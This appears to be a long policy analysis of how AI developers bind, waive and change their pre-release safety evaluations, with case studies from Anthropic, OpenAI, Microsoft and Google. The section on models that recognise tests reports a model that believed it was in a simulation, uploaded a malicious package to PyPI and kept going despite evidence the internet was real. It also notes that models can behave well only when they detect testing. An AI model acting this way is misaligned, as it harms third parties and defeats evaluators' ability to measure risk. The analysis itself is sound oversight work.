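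Binding results can also discourage honest evaluation. Engineers may train a model towards a test it has to pass, and managers may avoid reaching an unwelcome conclusion. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw this danger in its old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it, and outsiders could have got a misleading picture of the risk.

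This is a good reason to separate the people who interpret a test from the people who lose out if the model fails it. It supports discretion only if discretion weakens the incentive to read results favourably, and that isn't obvious. A chief executive who can release Heron after a fail still has to explain the fail to customers, so she too would prefer a favourable reading.

### Models that recognise a test

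A test is also less useful if the model believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It later found a fourth, from January. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it.

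Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue, and acknowledged that it had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its audit before release.

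The company then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. In every case the newer models first stated, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated.

It is hard to know how that 30 per cent should affect a decision-maker's choice. The newer models might behave properly on the real internet, in which case a gate would block them because of a false alarm, or they might make the same excuse there, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies outside the simulation and regards building tests that represent real behaviour as an open research problem. OpenAI's finding that some models heed warnings more in real use than in comparable tests is another reason for caution.

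Recognising the test can also help a dangerous model pass. Suppose a third of the dangerous models in the worked example notice the test and behave well during it. The test then flags about 53 per cent of dangerous models instead of 80, and a developer that obeys every flag releases 47 dangerous models per thousand planned releases, up from 20. The power to override flags does not help, because the test did not flag these models.

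Managers need discretion to hold back a model that has passed. OpenAI used something like this discretion when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without citing a published pass mark. A binding rule can preserve it by blocking release after a fail without requiring release after a pass. The evidence on recognition is therefore a strong reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to let managers release a model that has failed.

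### Anthropic and the problem of stopping alone

Even a perfect test would not remove the pressure from competitors. If Heron's developer holds back its model, customers may turn to a rival that tests less. Anthropic relied on this argument on 24 February 2026, when it dropped the industry's best-known promise to pause.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could not meet its own safety procedures, with a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course for imminent global catastrophe. News reports and critics often overlook this exception and describe the promise as unconditional. The second version of the policy widened the exception. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, and would then acknowledge the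 overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It said that if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

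Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and published two narrower promises to delay. Both concerned "highly capable" models, which it provisionally defined as those able to produce in one year the AI progress that would take two years at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Under the first promise, if Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay as needed until it could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. Under the second, if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that case, it would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

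Version 3.0 changed what happens when information is missing. Under the old policy, Anthropic kept its safeguards unless it could point to a competitor without them. Now it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it acknowledges that it often won't have enough information to know whether either situation applies. It would then have to use its best judgement, and the policy no longer makes delay the default.

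### When stopping alone makes things worse

The argument about competitors holds only if stopping a release would increase the risk from rivals by more than the risk it removes. Suppose that releasing Heron would add 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and that a careless rival's model adds 5, for a total of about 6. If Heron's developer stops and the rival carries on as before, the total falls to 5. Stopping increases the total only if the rival's contribution rises above 6. That could happen if the rival gains Heron's customers and speeds up, or if safety research by Heron's developer had been making both models safer.

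A pause might also influence other people. Williams and Freund think a pause by Anthropic would have credibly signaled that the company took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the wider problem. Suppose stopping would normally push the rival's contribution up to 7, but might instead alarm governments into restraining both companies, which would cut the total to 1. Stopping would then reduce the expected risk if the chance of that response were above one in six. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance, and much of the dispute over Anthropic's decision is about how high it is.

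Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it in his own name in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He admits that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself irrevocably, and in the comments he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also argues in the comments that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he and many others had hoped for.

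Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them to the mast. Another objection in the same thread is that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment whenever they like. This is close to Kydland and Prescott's point. If staff, rivals and the public expect a company to rewrite its rule when it becomes burdensome, they will plan as though the rule did not exist.

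Habryka nonetheless thought Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he considered unworkable, but that it should be held to account for breaking a promise. The blogger Zvi takes a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He prefers an open change to a quiet breach later, but thinks people had relied on the promise and that breaking it makes future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He also worries that any developer can now justify a risky release by pointing to a worse developer.

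Others have defended the change by arguing that the political situation is different now. Zvi quotes the researcher known as davidad, who thought voluntary commitments were worth making in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but no longer sees that as plausible. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in the LessWrong thread that the case for such policies had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which had become extremely unlikely. An early defence of these policies, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, also warned that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation, but predicted that the policies would make a pause more likely.

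Williams and Freund started out rather negative about version 3.0 and became more favourable as they studied it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer candour about that to a promise the company would not keep. They think that if Anthropic kept the pledge but relied on the exception, it would be tempted to understate how much risk its own models added. But they point out that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation of everyone, and that Anthropic seems to be doing less of this than its own reasoning calls for.

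The critics are right that Anthropic's earlier promise was less dependable than many of its own staff made it sound. The company has a reasonable case for not keeping the promise, but it rests on a guess about how rivals and governments would respond to a pause. The case also applies only to pausing. A rival's carelessness gives Heron's developer no reason to skip a test that takes a few days, since it could run the test, learn what Heron can do, and still decide to go ahead.

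### Binding some results and not others

This suggests a position between full binding and full discretion. The developer must always complete a required step. A bad result blocks the release if the test is valid and the possible harm is severe. Otherwise, managers may release the model despite a bad result if they write down their reasons.

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) offers a way to decide which results should bind. In his analysis, lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Under a standard such as "drive with reasonable care", whoever judges a driver decides afterwards what reasonable care required. A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard but less work to apply in each case, so rules make most sense for decisions that come up often in much the same form.

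Suppose Heron's developer spends $3 million to design the break-in test and agree on a pass mark, then $100,000 to apply them to each release. Without a pass mark, experts must judge the safeguards anew for each release, which costs $500,000. After the initial expense, the rule saves $400,000 per release, so its total cost is lower from the eighth release onwards. But if new attack methods make the test obsolete after every four releases, the rule costs $850,000 per release and never becomes cheaper. A developer should therefore be more willing to bind itself to a test that will last, or to one where a mistake would do so much damage that the expense of keeping the test current hardly matters.

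Kaplow also separates when a rule gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule fixed in advance can be detailed, so it doesn't have to block many safe models. For example, the developer could write down before the test that harmless network scans don't count as break-ins, or that a model offered only to vetted hospital defenders may have up to six break-ins. This would remove some false alarms without leaving anything for managers to decide in launch week. It won't help with situations that nobody foresaw, and each added exception gives engineers another category to argue about.

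The case for always requiring completion is simpler. Most arguments for discretion concern what to do with a result, and managers need a result before they can use that discretion. In the worked example, when the harm is $2 billion, skilled managers cut the average cost from $200 million to about $57 million, but only because someone has run the test. Testing for small harms may not be worth the time. When the harm is $40 million, the same managers save about $1.5 million per release, little more than the cost of one day's delay. A developer should leave such a test off the required list unless it is quick, so that staff do not come to treat required steps as a formality.

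Whether a test is valid enough to bind should depend on evidence. Heron's developer could prepare forty copies of the model with faults planted in their screening, and forty without. If the test flagged 32 of the faulty copies and 6 of the sound ones, it would match the accuracy assumed in the worked example. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so these figures would probably overstate the test's accuracy. Testers should also look for signs that the model recognised that it was being tested.

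The developer should decide whether a release evaluation is binding before anyone runs it. After a fail, managers will find flaws in the test they would never have looked for after a pass. Outside evaluators could make the assessment, although that moves part of the problem to them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with such evaluators amid many questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

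The middle position is weakest where the harm could be severe and nobody has a valid test. Tests of whether a model would deceive its developers or escape their control are among the least settled, so for some of the worst risks, developers would only have to give written reasons. A developer could also avoid a binding requirement by neglecting to improve a poor test.

One remedy is to reverse the burden of proof, so that a model that may pose severe dangers stays inside the company until its developer makes a strong argument that they are contained. Anthropic recommends roughly this for the whole industry. But someone must judge whether the argument is strong enough, and if the chief executive does, the decision is again discretionary. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge these arguments. If countries do this through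 national regulation, it wants them to try to harmonise their rules.

Such an arrangement would also address competitive pressure, which no company can remove by improving its own rules. If every developer had to pass the same break-in test, Heron's developer would no longer lose customers to a rival that had skipped it. A law in one country would bind only companies selling there, so a developer elsewhere could still release an untested model.

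## Waivers, exceptions and changes to the rules

Even a developer that intends to complete every required step will sometimes be unable to. An outside laboratory may close for repairs, or the only qualified testers may fall ill the week before launch. If the rules allow no exceptions, staff must delay a release that may be safe, break the rule, or pass off hurried testing as the full evaluation. A waiver gives them another option, but it can also make the rule ineffective, depending on who may grant it and on what terms.

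### What ISO 9001 requires before a release

Manufacturers had rules for waiving release checks long before AI developers did. Clause 8.6 of ISO 9001:2015, the international standard for quality management, forbids a company to release a product before the planned checks have been satisfactorily completed, unless a relevant authority and, where applicable, the customer approve an exception. The company must keep evidence that the product met its acceptance criteria and a record of who authorised the release.

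The rule still binds because the product stays in the warehouse if nobody acts. Someone with authority has to approve the exception, and an auditor can find out who did.

Clause 8.7 covers products that don't meet their requirements. The company may correct the fault, hold the product back, inform the customer, or get permission to accept the product as it is (a "concession" in the standard). It must record the fault, what it did about it, any concession and who made the decision. For an AI model, a concession after a failed test would be an override. Heron's developer needs a waiver if nobody has run the break-in test, but a manager who has seen nine break-ins should not be able to call the test "incomplete" and apply for a waiver.

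ISO 9001 lets the company choose the relevant authority, which could be its sales director, and clause 8.6 sets no time limit on the approval. The customer's consent is also a weaker justification for releasing an AI model than for releasing a batch of steel brackets. A hospital that buys Heron can accept the risk to its own network, but it can't consent for people a stranger might use Heron to harm.

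### The parts of a sound waiver

A waiver for an AI evaluation therefore needs more safeguards than ISO 9001 provides. Staff should request it before the release, because afterwards the request is only an excuse for a skipped step, and whoever receives it will feel pressure to approve what has already happened. The person who signs it should not be responsible for the launch date. If Heron's chief executive can waive a test herself, she has to comply with it only when she wants to. A board committee, or a risk officer who reports to the board, would be a better choice.

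A team requesting a waiver should explain why it can't complete the required step in time. A tight schedule shouldn't count as a reason, since most launches have one. The team should also offer either other evidence about the same risk or limits on use that reduce it, in place of the missing result.

A waiver with an expiry date only postpones the step. The waiver should state what will happen if the step is still unfinished on that date, because people tend to extend deadlines that have no consequences. The developer should tell the board about the waiver before launch, while the board can still object, and should disclose it to the public in the system card. If the details would help an attacker, the developer can withhold them and disclose only that the waiver exists.

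A waiver for Heron's delayed biology study might read as follows.

> Waiver 4, requested on 1 March, allows us to launch Heron as planned on 15 March before completing the expert biology study, in which twelve virologists work with the model for two weeks. The outside laboratory flooded on 20 February and cannot start the study before 22 March, and neither of the two other laboratories we asked can start sooner. As substitute evidence, we ran all five automated biology tests on the launch version with its refusals removed. Heron scored below our previous model, Egret, on every test, and Egret did not reach the High threshold in the expert study it completed in October. Our head of biology objected because she believes the automated tests miss practical laboratory skills, and her note is attached. Until the study is complete, Heron will refuse all requests for laboratory work on the listed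 pathogens, including requests from vetted users, and we will not publish its weights or let customers retrain it. The waiver expires on 30 April, and if the study is unfinished, we will withdraw Heron from public use that day. Only the board may extend the waiver, and only once. The chief risk officer, who reports to the board and has no responsibility for the launch date, approved the waiver, and we notified the board on 2 March. The system card will include this waiver.

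The flood is a good reason because it would have stopped the study whether managers expected Heron to pass or fail. The ban on publishing weights matters because the developer could withdraw a hosted model on 30 April but could not recall copies others had downloaded.

The approval depends most on the comparison with Egret. Anthropic used a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.8. For chemical and biological risks, it ran only automated tests and left out expert red teaming and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. It reasoned that Opus 4.8 did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model it had already assessed. Anthropic did not need a waiver, because its policy does not require those studies for every release, but it had to answer the same question of whether other evidence could replace them.

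Anthropic reports 21 biology scores for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scored lower on 16, the same on three and higher on two. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an analysis on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's argument holds only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview on any relevant measure. Anthropic discounts the two exceptions, and the scores as a whole support its conclusion. But on one measure of evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, Opus 4.8 scored 0.457 and Mythos Preview only 0.088. Anyone asked to sign a waiver on such evidence should ask why Opus 4.8 scored so much higher on that measure.

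### How waivers decay: the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by William Rogers, reported in June 1986 that NASA had known of trouble with the O-rings for years.

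After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through a primary O-ring and damaged the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem was serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for six consecutive flights before Challenger's final launch. The senior officials who approved that launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers. The Rogers Commission found that NASA had no system that required every level of management to consider launch constraints and waivers.

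Mulloy's waivers would have failed several of the conditions above. The manager responsible for the boosters signed them, they did not require anyone to fix the joint by a set date, and they never reached the people who made the final decision.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that managers did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives. She had expected to find that they broke rules, but found that waivers were an established NASA procedure and that people had largely followed it. She attributes the decision to launch to the normalisation of deviance. Engineers had not expected any damage to the O-rings, but when they found some, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Similar damage on the next flight then looked normal, and slightly worse damage looked like a small departure from normal. Each decision seemed reasonable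 compared with the previous one, so the standard loosened considerably without anyone deciding to change it.

A run of good outcomes makes this worse. If Heron's developer waived the same test for six models, each with a one-in-twenty chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 74 per cent chance that none of them caused one. Managers might then conclude that the test was unnecessary, although six releases without a disaster would be very weak evidence for that.

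A developer can catch this kind of drift by counting waivers for each step. For example, one with three required evaluations might grant five waivers over six releases, never more than one per release. Someone reviewing one launch at a time would see nothing alarming. A count by step might show that four of the five waivers were for the biology study, so four of the six models never went through it.

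Three waivers of the same step in six releases is a sensible trigger for a review. If accidents prevented a step in one release in ten, three or more waivers in six releases would occur only about 1.6 per cent of the time. A developer with ten required steps would then have about a 15 per cent chance of an unnecessary review over those six releases, and that review would take a few meetings. If managers habitually waived a step half the time, they would reach the trigger about two times in three. For steps that guard against the worst harms, two waivers might be enough to require a review.

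Nobody should be able to waive the step again during the review. The reviewers might find that the developer needs a second laboratory, or that the study takes too long and a shorter one would be as informative. They might also find that the step is useless, in which case the developer should remove it openly.

### Exceptions tied to competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic also have rules that make their obligations depend on what rivals do. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in a field if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that field without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information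 to support that claim.

These conditions cover much of what a good waiver contains, including reasons, remaining limits and public notice. But the clause sets no expiry date, so the lower standard could stay in force after the rival improved.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival can still allow a large drop in protection. Suppose Heron's screening must block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a careless rival releases a similar model that blocks 60 per cent. Heron's developer could drop to 65 per cent and still keep the promise. A third company could then cite them both to justify settling at 70. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk. Weakening Heron's screening may add little danger if criminals can already get the same help from the rival, but it could add a great deal if Heron is better at biology.

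Appendix A of Anthropic's policy, which contains the company's two narrower promises to delay, starts from the opposite default. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to a model that has crossed the relevant threshold. For OpenAI, that threshold is High or Critical. For Anthropic, it is the threshold for automating AI research, and a model that crosses it is called "highly capable".

| What the company knows about its rivals | OpenAI's 2025 clause | Anthropic's Appendix A |
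|---|---|---|
| Too little to judge their safeguards | OpenAI keeps its full requirements. | Anthropic has no duty to delay and uses its judgement. |
| One has released a comparable model with weak safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, subject to the conditions. | Anthropic has no duty to delay. |
| All those with comparable models have strong safeguards | OpenAI keeps its full requirements. | Anthropic delays until its safeguards are at least as good. |
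| None will soon have a comparable model | OpenAI keeps its full requirements. | Anthropic delays until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. |

Anthropic also makes a milder promise in the appendix. If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay a release to do so. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also commits to keep at least its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, whatever other companies do.

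If Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on the risk that rivals already pose, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. OpenAI's conditions include no duty to encourage regulation. But under OpenAI's clause, a firm that can't find out what its rivals are doing must keep its safeguards. This is likely to be the usual situation, since developers reveal little about their unreleased models.

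Appendix A may soon matter in practice. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a share-offering document of 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold.

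Both statements can be true, because either a company's pace of progress or a single model's abilities can meet the threshold. But the appendix applies to highly capable models that a developer has built or will soon build, so it is debatable whether the November finding triggers it. Even if it does, Anthropic would also need the evidence about its competitors that the appendix requires, which is hard to get while several companies are training frontier models in secret.

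### Changing the rule instead of asking for a waiver

A developer that can't justify a waiver may be able to change the rule instead. An amendment affects every later release, so it ought to be harder to obtain than a waiver. At Anthropic, changing the policy is harder than approving an ordinary release, because the board must approve any change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also publishes the new version by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes.

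California's SB 53 allows more time, giving a large developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and its justification. Heron's developer could raise its limit from two break-ins to ten on Monday, launch Heron on Tuesday despite nine break-ins, and argue that it had complied as long as it published the new framework and its justification within 30 days.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), graded sets of safeguards. In 2023 the company said it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On 22 May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that day that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4.

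Anthropic told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated, and later added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", which would show that a model was approaching the next level, and that these were still missing.

Anthropic had dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1. It explained in the changelog that dangerous abilities do not fall naturally into discrete levels, so defining a new level each time would add needless complexity. The company promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Obsolete corrected its article to say that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the company's website. But the summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's update page mentions only the new promise.

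Anthropic broke no rule that was in force when it released Claude Opus 4, and a careful reader could have found the change beforehand. The company's reason for the change is also plausible, since a model may be far more dangerous in biology than in AI research. But the old promise required the company to design its next set of tests before it needed them, while the company can fulfill its new duty to reconsider thresholds without designing any new tests.

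Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before the release. Under it, the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a general method of bypassing its refusals than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

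### The weapons threshold of May 2026

On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for models that help create new chemical or biological weapons. Previously, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a weapon without recruiting one. Anthropic (2026) published the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June.

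Anthropic says in its policy that it revised the threshold to better track "the threat model of concern". The system card for Opus 4.8 calls the revision a clarification of what the threshold had always meant. It adds that the company's earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also show that they had not crossed the new one.

Critics reject the word "clarification". Zvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, calls the new threshold strictly harder to cross and thinks it rests on the mistaken assumption that scarce expertise is the only obstacle that matters. The LessWrong analysis also concludes that Anthropic raised the threshold.

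They are right that a model must provide more help to cross the new threshold. A model that saved an expert team a year of work but couldn't replace its leading scientist might cross the old threshold and not the new one. But the new threshold isn't "strictly harder" to cross, because Anthropic also lowered the amount of harm required. The old threshold applied to weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons with comparable consequences. A model that could replace a top specialist in designing a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, but no worse, would cross only the new threshold.

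Anthropic's reassurance about its earlier arguments also leaves out the more important case, a later model that falls short of the new threshold but would have crossed the old one. The reassurance covers models that fell short of the old threshold, which will naturally fall short of the new one too if it is usually harder to cross. The simplest way to check for the omitted case is to judge the next few models against both thresholds.

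### How to tell learning from retreat

You can't tell why a company changed a rule from the date alone, because the change may fall shortly before a launch by coincidence. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. If a developer launches a model every six weeks, a third of all days fall in the two weeks before a launch.

The reason for a rule change is better evidence of whether the developer learned something or relaxed the rule. A reason that would have been just as good before anyone tested the pending model is more credible than one that surfaced with an awkward result. It also helps if the developer has replaced whatever protection the change removed. For example, when Anthropic doubled the interval between its full assessments to six months, it had just finished one set three days late. That change counts as learning if the later evaluations were more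 thorough, and as relaxing the rule if they were the same tests run half as often.

A company also deserves more suspicion if its other changes only ever loosen its rules. Anthropic's have gone both ways. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it began promising completely unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance, because some of the information was so sensitive.

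The July revision also narrowed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic specified that a model would not cross it if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. According to Zinner, METR later calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August Risk Report that AI progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. The threshold requires a factor of 2. A small change in wording could decide the outcome when a result is this close to the threshold. Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November, so the narrower wording did not stop it from reaching an unwelcome conclusion.

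Outsiders can judge these changes only if they can compare the old rule with the new one. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the full text of safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, with the dates it set and removed each one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, including both revised thresholds. Developers should also state plainly which requirements have become weaker, since few readers will compare two twenty-page documents line by line.

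Zvi treats Anthropic's policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can rewrite it. That is too dismissive, since changes need the board's approval and leave a public record. But a rule gives little protection if the developer can change it while a model is awaiting release.

A weaker rule should apply only to models whose release evaluations have not yet begun, but a stricter one can take effect immediately. If Heron were already in testing when its developer relaxed the limit on break-ins, Heron would still have to meet the old limit. If the old rule required a biology study that had turned out to be worthless, the developer could ask for a waiver. The waiver would need a signature from someone who isn't responsible for the launch date and a notice in the system card.

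## How required steps have been missed

Unlike a waiver, a skipped step often leaves no record. Outsiders usually learn of one only when a former employee talks about it or someone notices that a company released a model before its safety report. The best-known cases differ in what was missing and in how far the company accepts that it broke a rule.

| Kind of omission | Case | What was missing | Does the company accept that it broke a rule? |
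|---|---|---|---|
| Approval not obtained | GPT-4 in Bing, India, 2022 | A safety board's approval | Microsoft has confirmed the test, but not that it broke a rule. |
| Done late or incompletely | Anthropic's evaluations, 2024 | Three days' punctuality, some basic methods and a tested safety margin | Yes |
| Report missing at release | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A model card | No. Google published the card 22 days later and denies breaking a commitment. |
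| Earlier results reused | Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Published evaluations of the update | No. Google says it ran additional tests. |
| Trigger disputed | Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026 | A published discussion of the model's risks | Anthropic does not appear to have answered. |

### GPT-4 in India: approval not obtained

In 2022, months before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested a version of it on Bing users in India. The joint Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review AI systems before release had not yet evaluated the model. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, gave this account in testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

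Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds details from a New Yorker investigation. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI board member, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which chief executive Sam Altman had not mentioned it. The researcher Jacob Hilton said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

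Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, but the company has since confirmed that they had. The evidence that the safety board had not approved the model comes instead from Campbell's testimony and the New Yorker's reporting.

Neither company appears to have published the board's rules, so outsiders can't tell whether the board had to approve every test on the public or only a full launch. What OpenAI's leaders knew is also unclear. Madhyamam reports that nobody told them at the time, yet someone at OpenAI must have known about the plan to advise against it. If the reports are right, Microsoft overrode OpenAI's advice and skipped the board's review.

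Campbell was worried about the precedent, though she did not think this version of GPT-4 posed a huge risk. She wanted OpenAI to have processes "we know are being followed reliably" by the time its models were more powerful. A company needs the review to find out whether the risk is low. A supporter of discretion might still think it sensible to save time on a low-risk test, but a company that skips the review whenever it feels confident will also skip it when its confidence is misplaced.

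In the same lawsuit, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about a different model. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she said Altman had once told her the company's lawyers had cleared the new model to bypass an internal safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no".

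This is one person's account of a conversation, and no court has ruled on it. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's shift away from its original non-profit form. Whether or not Murati is right, her testimony shows the danger of a spoken exemption. If the rules had required a written waiver signed by a lawyer, she could have asked to see it.

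### Anthropic's 2024 self-review: steps done late or incompletely

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy required a full set of evaluations every three months, whether or not the company was about to launch anything. In October 2024, Anthropic issued the second version and published a review that listed four shortfalls in how it had followed the first.

| Subject of the rule | What Anthropic did | What it changed afterwards |
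|---|---|---|
| Evaluations every three months | Finished the latest set three days late | Extended the interval to six months |
| Placeholder tasks for testing autonomy | Used updated tasks without first amending the policy | Rewrote the ambiguous wording |
| Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full abilities | Left some basic techniques out of some evaluations | Began tracking such gaps systematically |
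| A sixfold safety margin | In one field, relied on observation and rough predictions | Updated the policy to acknowledge the problem |

Anthropic concluded that all four posed "minimal risk" to the safety of its models. That is easy to believe of the three days, which the teams spent improving their elicitation, and of the new autonomy tasks, which Anthropic considered a better measure of the ability being tested and which broke the policy only under one interpretation.

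The gaps in elicitation could have mattered more. The missing techniques included chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which testers give the model several attempts and keep the best. A model that solves a coding task on one attempt in five has about an 89 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A criminal who can check whether a program works can keep trying, so a test that allows one attempt may greatly understate the danger.

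Anthropic thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, and it disclosed the gaps in an internal Capability Report. It may well have been right about the risk, but outsiders can't check because they can't compare the scores with and without the missing techniques.

The shortfall in the safety margin also affects how much the other shortfalls matter. The margin meant, roughly, that a model that passed its tests should still be safe if Anthropic scaled it up sixfold. If the computing power behind the company's models were quadrupling every three months, three extra days would add about 5 per cent, well within that margin. In one field, however, Anthropic had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the margin. It explained that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind, and that abilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew.

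Anthropic's remedy for three of the four shortfalls included changing the policy. This was reasonable where the old rule required something nobody knew how to do. It was less clearly necessary for a deadline missed by three days, because Anthropic could have kept the three-month interval and allowed short extensions with written reasons. Anthropic also concluded that it needed to track its own compliance better.

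This is the only one of the five cases in which the company itself reported and accepted the breach. Outsiders could not have discovered from Anthropic's published documents that its testers had left out best-of-N.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: report missing at release

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to everyone for free, without a model card. PauseAI, a group that campaigns against rapid AI development, describes the model in its chronology *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* as arguably the most capable any company had released.

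At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a safety report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. As Nolan and Kahn (2025) explain in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, these reports were to include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. In Seoul in 2024, Google also promised to assess a model's risks before deployment and to "explain how, if at all, external actors" such as governments took part in the assessment.

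On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published one because it considered the model an experimental release. Google published the six-page card on 16 April, along with a "preview" version of the model that PauseAI describes as essentially the same as the experimental one. Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, report that Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report with the final version.

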